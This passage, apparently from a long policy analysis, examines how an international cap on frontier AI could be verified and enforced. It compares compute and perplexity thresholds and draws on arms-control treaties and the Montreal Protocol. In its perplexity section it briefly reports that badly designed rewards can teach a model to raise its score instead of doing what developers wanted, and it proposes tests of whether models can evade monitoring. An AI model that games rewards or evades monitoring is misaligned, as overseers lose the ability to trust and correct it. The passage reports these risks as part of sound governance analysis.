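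Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. The table shows them along with physical inspection.

| Method | What it could show | Can states use it now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Where declared chips are | Yes, with the host's consent | Exposes other secrets; misses undeclared sites |
| Security features built into chips | What work a chip has done | Only in part | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; old chips may need replacing |
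| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | No | Needs new equipment that both sides trust |
| Sensors, such as power meters, plus re-running samples of work | Whether declared work explains all the activity | No | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of breach | Yes | Depends on staff being willing to talk |
| Staff interviews | Any kind of breach | Yes | People may lie successfully |
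| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Yes | Hard for others to confirm |

Methods that depend on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, need the least preparation and have exposed real programmes. A defector revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq's remaining secrets came out when Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. But other governments can't control when someone defects, and a one-party state can do a great deal to frighten its engineers into silence. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about whistleblowers and interviews, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear.

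Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If five methods each have a 10% chance of catching a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, just above the 39% that the repeated game required. This calculation holds only if the methods fail independently. A state could defeat whistleblowers, interviews and inspections of declared sites at once by running a secret site with carefully chosen staff.

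Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. Baker and colleagues think that, until that research succeeds, determined states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based checks. But Scher and Thiergart say more physical access can often make up for missing technology, and they conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice if governments want it enough.

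Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests why governments may be reluctant to accept verification. The devices meant to confirm compliance without revealing models, data or code are unfinished, and physical access reveals much more than they would. Verification with today's methods is therefore possible mainly between states willing to expose a good deal to each other. An agreement could also treat refusing an inspection as a breach, a rule that Baker and colleagues compare with practice in nuclear non-proliferation. The inspecting state would then not have to prove what was hidden, but after Iraq, governments should be careful about inferring guilt from a refusal.

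### Why compute thresholds erode

A fixed cap on training operations would become outdated as training methods improve, even if operations could be counted perfectly. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. His colleague Sam McCandlish said these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far fewer operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A treaty that capped training at 10²⁶ operations, the number that triggered reporting under Biden's order, would therefore have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

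Lowering the threshold makes verification harder. If a dangerous model takes a tenth of the computing it once did, the data centre in the example above has to account for 96% of its chip-hours instead of 60%, and the country for 99.96%. Verification also has to cover smaller data centres and many companies that are doing nothing dangerous. A compute cap can still slow the leading developers, who get better models from more computing whatever methods they use, but it needs frequent revision and increasingly intrusive inspection.

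### Limiting perplexity instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. Before developers teach a model particular skills, they pretrain it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

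log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n.

A perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* scores models on how well they predict a set of the company's own code, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. An OpenAI model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified goal. A compute threshold erodes, but this limit would not, because a model that predicts better gets a lower score however little computing its training took.

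Pachocki acknowledges several difficulties. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows how close to 0 a model's score can get, since some text is unpredictable. Perplexity also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

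Anthropic's reply, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcomed the disclosure and published the company's own loss figures, but argued that the measure was not enough by itself. Kaplan compared losses with scores on a broad capability index, in which higher is better. IT之家 reported these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
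|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The difference in capability comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to rely more on this stage, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score instead of doing what its developers wanted. He also expects developers to game the measure. He would combine checks including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors stationed at companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

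Between rival states, perplexity would also be harder to verify than computing power. An inspector can count chips without access to a model, but measuring perplexity means running the model on text that was not in its training data. Kaplan's tests of finished models need similar access, and a government may refuse to let foreigners examine its most advanced system. States would probably have to start with a cap on computing power and add tests of the models once they trusted the equipment for running them confidentially.

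### How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

A government that waits for better verification tools may lose any ability to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies three likely ways this could happen: chips spread into too many hands, training methods keep improving, and someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model. The first two make each other worse, because a government that could once watch a few large data centres would have to watch a growing number of small ones. A released model is even harder to control, because no treaty can recall copies people have already downloaded.

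Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when governments are about to lose this ability, and recommends acting early on measures that preserve it and cost relatively little. Even governments that have not decided whether to restrain AI could follow this advice. The work that Scher and Thiergart say has to begin early includes tracking existing chips and securing models against theft. A chip register would not restrain anyone by itself, but governments could compile one far more easily while a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips than after millions more have been sold.

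## Checking whether it would survive rivalry and war

A government that has kept an agreement for years may drop it once a rival grows stronger or war becomes more likely. Limits on warships, nuclear weapons and landmines are the best evidence of how promises of restraint hold up under this pressure, because many of the states that agreed to them thought they might one day fight each other.

### Battleships between the wars

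In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which halted most battleship construction for ten years and fixed the relative sizes of the five fleets. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. To meet these limits, the United States had to scrap 30 ships it had built or planned, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

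Japanese admirals wanted a fleet at least 70% as large as the American one, which they thought they needed to win a Pacific war. Japan settled for 60% because the Americans and British agreed not to fortify more of their Pacific islands, so an American fleet would have fewer bases on its way to Japan. For five years the treaty seemed to work very well, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the naval conferences. But the navies kept competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927, but another succeeded in London in 1930, when governments were desperate to save money after the stock-market crash.

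The London agreement ruined its supporters in Japan. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get it past the navy, and a gunman shot him six weeks after he won final approval. The admiral who had led the opposition then drove the agreement's supporters out of influential posts. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and in December 1934 gave the two years' notice the Washington treaty required. The limits ended in December 1936, almost 15 years after the Washington treaty was signed.

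Japan withdrew from the naval limits lawfully, and its rivals did little to stop it. According to the Naval Institute's history, American and British leaders no longer thought the limits essential and were confident of winning a naval race. In 1921 politicians had believed that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s building warships looked like a way to revive the economy. An AI cap would lack the naval limits' early economic appeal, because it would discourage private investment rather than save public money.

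### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded more than 100 nuclear devices in 1958, then stopped while they negotiated a permanent ban, according to Masters and Baumgartner in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*. The pause was voluntary and nobody inspected it. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, about two weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union announced that it would start testing again. By early November it had exploded more than 50 devices, including the largest bomb in history. A series that long must have taken months to prepare in secret. The Americans resumed underground tests in September, and President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

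Even so, in August 1963 the same three governments agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Any party can leave the treaty on three months' notice, but none has. It has probably lasted because it requires less than the moratorium did. It allows underground tests, and the United States conducted more tests after signing it than before. Other countries could also detect a forbidden explosion from outside, so no party had to admit inspectors. France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but their programmes were too small to drive the larger powers out of the treaty.

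The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit underground tests as well, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of them have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). They include the United States and China, which have signed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Yet of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. States have largely observed the ban even though it is not in force. The major powers already have data from their earlier tests, and a government that resumed testing would give its rivals an excuse to do the same.

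Without a treaty in force, however, governments have no agreed way to settle accusations. In February 2026 American officials said that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. Its operators could not determine the cause because both events were far weaker than the smallest explosion the network can currently identify, equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) quotes the head of the monitoring organisation, who pointed out that the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it takes effect. President Trump had already threatened in October 2025 to resume American testing.

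### Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that these countries held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and that the United States and Russia owned 90% of them.

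Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, while the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Almost every country has joined. Four other countries have nuclear weapons today: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined and later announced that it was leaving. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had handed over the Soviet weapons on their territory by the end of 1996.

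The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine overstates what the treaty achieved. His number was a warning rather than a careful forecast, and some countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. Still, the treaty has brought inspectors into civilian nuclear sites around the world, and a member government that wanted a bomb had to hide its work from them or openly leave the treaty.

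In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. An agreement with the United States the next year froze its plutonium production, but in 2002 American officials accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make bomb material. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, claiming to have served all but one day of the required three months' notice a decade earlier. It tested a bomb in October 2006. Besides notice, the treaty required North Korea only to explain which extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and no other body had to accept the explanation.

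The treaty's members meet every five years or so to review it. In May 2026, the review conference ended without an agreed statement for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that the United States insisted on wording that Iran must never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected because the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) noted that Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025.

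A failed conference does not release anyone from the treaty. A more serious danger is that governments will conclude that restraint makes them less safe. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, then attacked it in 2014. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, and Iran had enriched uranium almost to weapons grade before it was attacked, so neither case proves that keeping a promise invites attack. But a state asked by China or the United States to give up advanced AI is likely to cite both cases.

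### Missile defence and medium-range missiles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Each could defend only its capital and one missile base, and from 1974 only one of the two. The rationale was that a country with strong defenses might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar in Siberia, at a site the treaty prohibited. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and demolished the radar.

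By 2001 the United States no longer feared a Soviet attack, and President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented it from building defences against terrorists and states such as Iran and North Korea. He gave six months' notice in December, and the United States left in June 2002, after almost 30 years in the treaty. It withdrew lawfully and without accusing Russia of a new breach, when no other state could match its power. The day after the withdrawal, Russia responded by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never taken effect. In 2018 President Putin presented new Russian weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

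The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, with inspectors from the other side watching. The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later of deploying it. Russia denied this. After years of fruitless complaints, the United States withdrew in August 2019, 31 years after the treaty took effect.

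The United States said it left the treaty because Russia was cheating, but American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built up a large force of missiles in the banned range. A state facing two rivals may not want to save a treaty with only one of them, even if that rival returns to compliance. Within three weeks of leaving, the United States tested a missile the treaty would have banned. In February 2026 it agreed with the Philippines to expand deployments there of weapons that include a launcher the treaty would also have banned.

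### The last limits on American and Russian warheads

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and gave each the right to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to stay within the limits. The treaty allowed only one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026) noted that this left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century.

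In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a better one instead. His officials wanted it to cover China as well as Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country would stay within the old limits for as long as the Americans did. An American official, asked about reports of an informal deal to keep to the limits for six months, said he knew of none.

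In August Russia said it was still keeping to the limits, but there were no talks on a successor treaty, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In October the Kremlin called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous and urged Washington to start negotiating, VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported. The limits may therefore have lasted longer than the treaty, but without inspectors each side has to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

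The main obstacle to a new treaty is disagreement about who should join. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, and could exceed 1,000 by 2030. China replies that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Russia wants Britain and France included, and both have been reluctant because their arsenals are much smaller. Each government can give a sensible reason for its position, but the disagreement has prevented any negotiation on numbers.

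The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 did not change this. Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests modest next steps, such as a promise by the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such an agreement with each of the other two. A more ambitious step would be for China to accept the old limit of 700 deployed launchers, which it is unlikely to exceed even if it loads every launcher it has. China might agree because the limit would not reduce its planned forces, but for the same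 reason its signature would be little evidence that it would accept a limit that did. The paper also warns that such a deal could become unstable without formal verification. Even a dialogue can end because of an unrelated dispute, as when China broke off earlier nuclear-risk talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Democracies that left the mine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans mines that explode when a person steps on or near them, because they keep killing civilians long after a war ends. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls these the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their countries all border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia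 never joined the treaty.

These countries had acted on their promises. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million mines by 2015. Parliaments approved the exits by large majorities that included opposition parties, so changes of government don't explain them. The countries gave the required six months' notice and broke no rule. An American or European promise on AI could end in the same way, with most politicians agreeing that circumstances had changed. Even a promise that can survive elections may therefore not survive a military threat.

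An unusual safeguard in the treaty prevents a country from completing its withdrawal while it is at war. Ukraine tried to avoid this in July 2025 by declaring that it had suspended the treaty's operation. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they could not make Ukraine comply. The safeguard may also encourage nervous governments to leave before a war starts. An AI agreement that forbade exits during a crisis would carry the same risk.

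### How the agreements ended

The table compares the ways states got out of their commitments and the pressures on them at the time.

| Agreement | Way out | Pressure from outside the deal | Changed technology | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty | Japan gave two years' notice | Small | Aircraft and submarines made battleships less important | Some ships exceeded size limits |
| Test moratorium | The Soviet Union announced new tests | French tests | New warhead designs to try out | Secret preparations |
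| NPT | North Korea claimed one day's notice was enough | None decisive | Small | Secret work on bomb materials |
| ABM Treaty | The United States gave six months' notice | Iranian and North Korean missiles | Better interceptors | A Soviet radar, later demolished |
| INF Treaty | The United States gave six months' notice | Chinese missiles | Small | A Russian cruise missile |
| New START | It expired | Chinese warheads | New kinds of Russian weapons | Russia blocked inspections |
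| Mine ban | Five countries gave six months' notice | Russia, which never joined | Small | None that led to the exits |

Most of these commitments ended lawfully. Even where one side cheated, the other usually used the exit clause to end the agreement, as the United States did with the INF Treaty. An exit clause lets the leaving state decide whether its supreme interests are in danger, so it gives rivals warning of a withdrawal but doesn't protect them from it.

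The value of that warning depends on how fast a state can act once it is free. Japan's rivals had two years' notice before the naval limits ended, and a battleship then took years more to build. An AI developer could be much faster. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks. A country could prepare the data, staff and software during a six-month notice period and have a forbidden model within a month or two after the period ended. The other parties would have to start preparing as soon as they received the notice, so a threat to leave could start a race.

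An expiry date lets a commitment lapse without anyone taking the blame for ending it. In theory, a known end date can also undermine an agreement much earlier. If both sides are sure they will race after the last year, neither has a reason to hold back in that year, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Russia and the United States do not seem to have behaved this way, since neither is known to have exceeded New START's warhead limit before it expired. They probably saw little to gain from deploying a few hundred more warheads a year early.

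Countries outside the agreement put pressure on five of the seven commitments in the table. The game of two states that can restrain or race shows why this matters. With δ at 0.9, the payoff from breaching at 20 and the payoff from a race at 2, each side keeps the deal only while restraint is worth at least

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8

a year to it. Restraint was originally worth 6. If a third country's growing strength reduced this to 3.5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the deal would fail even though both parties had kept it. A cap agreed only by the United States and China could come under this pressure from any country that acquired enough chips and skilled researchers, or from a company that moved there.

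New technology weakened agreements more slowly, usually by making a limit seem less relevant or leaving more attractive. By 2001, for instance, American interceptors had improved enough that the United States thought it could soon build the missile defences it had agreed not to build. A cap on AI would face this pressure from the start, because companies would keep learning what a model just above the limit could do for them.

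Cheating has ended fewer agreements than the history of secret biological weapons might suggest. The ABM Treaty lasted more than a decade after the Soviet Union breached it with a radar, because the United States still wanted the treaty and the Soviet Union eventually corrected the breach. The INF Treaty collapsed after Russia breached it with a missile, partly because the United States had another reason to leave. A breach is therefore most likely to end an agreement that the other side already has reason to leave.

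These cases also give a rough estimate of how often such agreements end. The naval treaty, the test moratorium, the 1963 test ban, the NPT, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START have been in force for a combined 212 years, and five of the seven have ended, or about 2.4 per hundred years in force. But the two still in force, the 1963 test ban and the NPT, put few limits on the main powers' arsenals, whereas an AI cap would limit the leading developers directly. The other five lasted a combined 92 years, which gives a rate of about 5.4% a year and a 57% chance of surviving for ten years. The sample is tiny and counts New START's planned expiry as a failure, but it supports using a figure near 5% a year.

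### Whether the agreements changed anything

A sceptic can argue that governments signed these agreements only when they already wanted the limits, and left when they stopped wanting them. Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). In the early 2000s the Bush administration intended to cut American warheads without any treaty, and wrote the cuts into one only because Russia insisted. Domestic budgets also accounted for some of the restraint that people credited to diplomacy. In the 1920s, Congress paid for just two of the eight large cruisers it had authorised, although the Washington treaty did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have.

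What states did after a limit ended gives some idea of how much it had held them back:

- In 1937, less than a year after the naval limits lapsed, Japan began building a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty's maximum was 35,000.
- The United States tested a previously banned missile almost immediately after leaving the INF Treaty, and has since sent launchers to Asia.
- After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States had installed only 44 long-range interceptors by 2017, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site. The treaty would still have banned them, because they protect the whole country, but difficult technology seems to have limited their number more than the treaty had.
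- Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again.

This evidence is limited because governments leave agreements when their aims change. Japan's giant battleship shows that the treaty would have restrained Japan in 1937, but not that it did so in 1925. But the INF Treaty also made both sides destroy a whole class of modern missiles they had recently deployed, which is hard to explain if the treaty only recorded what they already planned to do.

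The fall in strategic warheads points the same way, though less clearly. The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed more than 10,000 in 1990. START, signed in 1991, brought both below 6,000, and New START lowered the limit to 1,550. The end of the Cold War would have produced some of these cuts anyway. But New START kept both countries below what they could easily have deployed, because their missiles could carry more warheads than the treaty allowed. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators in February 2026 that Russia could load extra warheads quickly if the Americans began to expand their own force.

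What a government wants often depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in the repeated game, and the sceptical view misses this too. An agreement that records a level of arms both sides would accept can keep them at that level, because it gives each a reason to expect the other to comply. It can do little once one side prefers to race regardless, as Japan did by 1934. The record therefore supports the moderate claim that arms agreements kept forces lower for 15 to 30 years, while the main parties still saw a benefit in mutual restraint, and that some agreements led those parties to give up weapons they would otherwise have kept.

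### How far AI resembles nuclear arms

AI resembles nuclear weapons most in its politics. In both cases, two countries lead, each fears what the other will do with an advantage, and neither wants to be bound while a third country catches up. Both technologies also depend on a scarce input that few suppliers can make, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. The NPT's record suggests that controlling such an input can slow a technology's spread for decades, even if it does not stop a determined government.

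But the amount of material needed for a bomb depends on physics and has barely changed. For decades, international inspectors have used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a country might make a bomb. The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability, however, keeps falling. A trained model is also much easier to copy than a warhead, and someone who steals a model does not need the chips that trained it.

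Ownership is probably the largest political difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments own nuclear weapons, so a president who agrees to dismantle missiles can order the armed forces to do it, and dismantling them usually saves money. Private companies own the most capable AI systems, have borrowed and raised money expecting to build better ones, and can sue or campaign against a law that stops them. An American president who promised China a cap would have to get it through Congress, defend it in court and enforce it against some of the world's richest companies. A Chinese leader would face fewer legal obstacles but could still be reluctant to hold back companies that the country's economic plans depend on.

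Privately owned facilities can be inspected, as commercial nuclear plants already are by international inspectors. A government that means to keep an AI agreement can also fine a company or close its data centre, a power nobody has over a state that breaks an arms treaty. This helps against companies that cheat on their own, but not against a government that quietly encourages them or moves the work into a secret military project.

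A small lead may also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) argues that the American force of about 1,550 deployed warheads is already more than enough to deter any attack. A rival that secretly added 200 would still face devastating retaliation, so it has little reason to cheat. With AI, a lead of a few months could be just as unimportant, or it could grow quickly if the leading system helped to build its successor. States that expect such a lead to grow will be far harder to hold to a cap than nuclear powers were.

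Restraint could be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons in one respect, because an AI system that its developers cannot control could harm them first. Building a warhead is not very dangerous to the country that builds it, since most of the danger comes from its use in war. A government convinced that uncontrolled AI threatened its own country would have a reason to hold back whatever its rivals did, and would have less need to trust them. No nuclear agreement had this advantage, but it depends on leaders believing in a danger that experts still dispute.

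The speed of AI development would strain the methods that made nuclear agreements work. Diplomats first discussed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1959, and it took effect in 1970. START came into force more than three years after it was signed, and the parties to New START did not complete its reductions until 2018. Over periods like these, the most capable AI systems would change many times, and an agreement could be obsolete before anyone had to comply with it.

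Governments can act faster without a treaty. Russia, for example, offered to keep to New START's limits for as long as the United States did. Two leaders could announce a matching pause in AI training within days, but either could end it just as quickly, as the Soviet Union did with the nuclear test moratorium in 1961. A few months of secret preparation would also give a state a bigger advantage in AI than a few hundred extra warheads give a nuclear power.

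## Comparing restraint on ozone-destroying chemicals and risky biology

Companies and researchers build most frontier AI, so past limits on industries and scientists may be a better guide to restraining it than arms treaties. The best known is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Its success needs explaining, because environmental treaties have had no measurable effect on average. Biologists have also agreed several times to hold back from experiments they knew how to do, with less consistent results.

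### Why the Montreal Protocol held

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and made the bubbles in insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. This ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. According to the OECD, the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments signed the *Montreal Protocol*, which at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s.

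The small number of producers made even that modest promise easier to enforce. A few companies dominated the industry, according to the International Science Council, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. The 46 original members included the United States, France, Germany and Japan, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so no early member risked restraining itself while most of the industry carried on.

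Producers also expected to have substitutes to sell. DuPont had shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. With a binding timetable, companies knew when that market would exist, and competitors could not undercut them with the old chemicals. Jehn (2026) contrasts this with climate policy, where the big industrial companies do not support phasing out fossil fuels.

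Countries that stayed out of the treaty lost trade. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports of them to non-members in 1993. Members also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-members. A non-member could escape the bans by proving that it fully met the treaty's limits, so the rules punished countries for using the chemicals rather than for refusing to sign.

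A simple calculation shows why such rules can draw in one country after another. Suppose a country gains g a year by staying out and would lose L a year if every other country stopped trading with it in these goods. If members account for a share m of that trade, staying out loses the country mL, so it does better to join once

m > g/L.

Suppose a country would gain 3 by staying out of the Montreal Protocol but lose 10 if all its trade in the controlled chemicals were cut off. It joins once members account for 30% of that trade. Its joining raises the members' share, so a country with more to gain from staying out may join next. By 2009 every country had ratified the treaty.

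Negotiators also had to decide what to limit. In an oral history from ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats, one participant recalls that the Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40% of what they made, so as the limits tightened they could have cut exports to keep supplying their own customers, leaving importing countries short. The treaty instead limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports.

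Poorer countries got extra time and financial help. Rich members pay into a fund that covers the agreed extra cost of complying, and developing countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs, 14 years longer than rich ones. All 142 of them met that deadline, according to the International Science Council. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, but in November 2026 members agreed on only $695 million for the next three years. Almost half of that is carried over from earlier, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the fund needed at least $1.23 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

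The treaty's most useful feature for AI is probably how members can tighten it. Under the current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. Members can then change the schedule for any chemical already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. Six months after notice, the change normally binds every member, including those that voted against it.

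Members used this power almost immediately. According to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, they met in London in June 1990 and replaced the goal of halving CFC use with a complete phase-out by 2000. The new schedule took effect the following March, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Two years after the London meeting, members brought the phase-out date forward to 1996. Adding a new family of chemicals is slower, because each country has to ratify the amendment. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Ten years later, 22 of the treaty's 198 parties had still not ratified it.

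By 2011 members had cut their use of ozone-destroying chemicals by about 98%, and developing countries had cut theirs by more than 87%, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012). KT Press now puts the overall cut at 99.5%. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

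The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. That use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), the study behind these figures, estimates that the leaks could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. An AI treaty that exempted small training runs or academic research could develop a similar gap.

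### How scientists caught a breach

Members reported that they had stopped making CFC-11, the main CFC in insulating foam, by the start of 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) found that the concentration was falling about half as fast as in the previous decade. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north.

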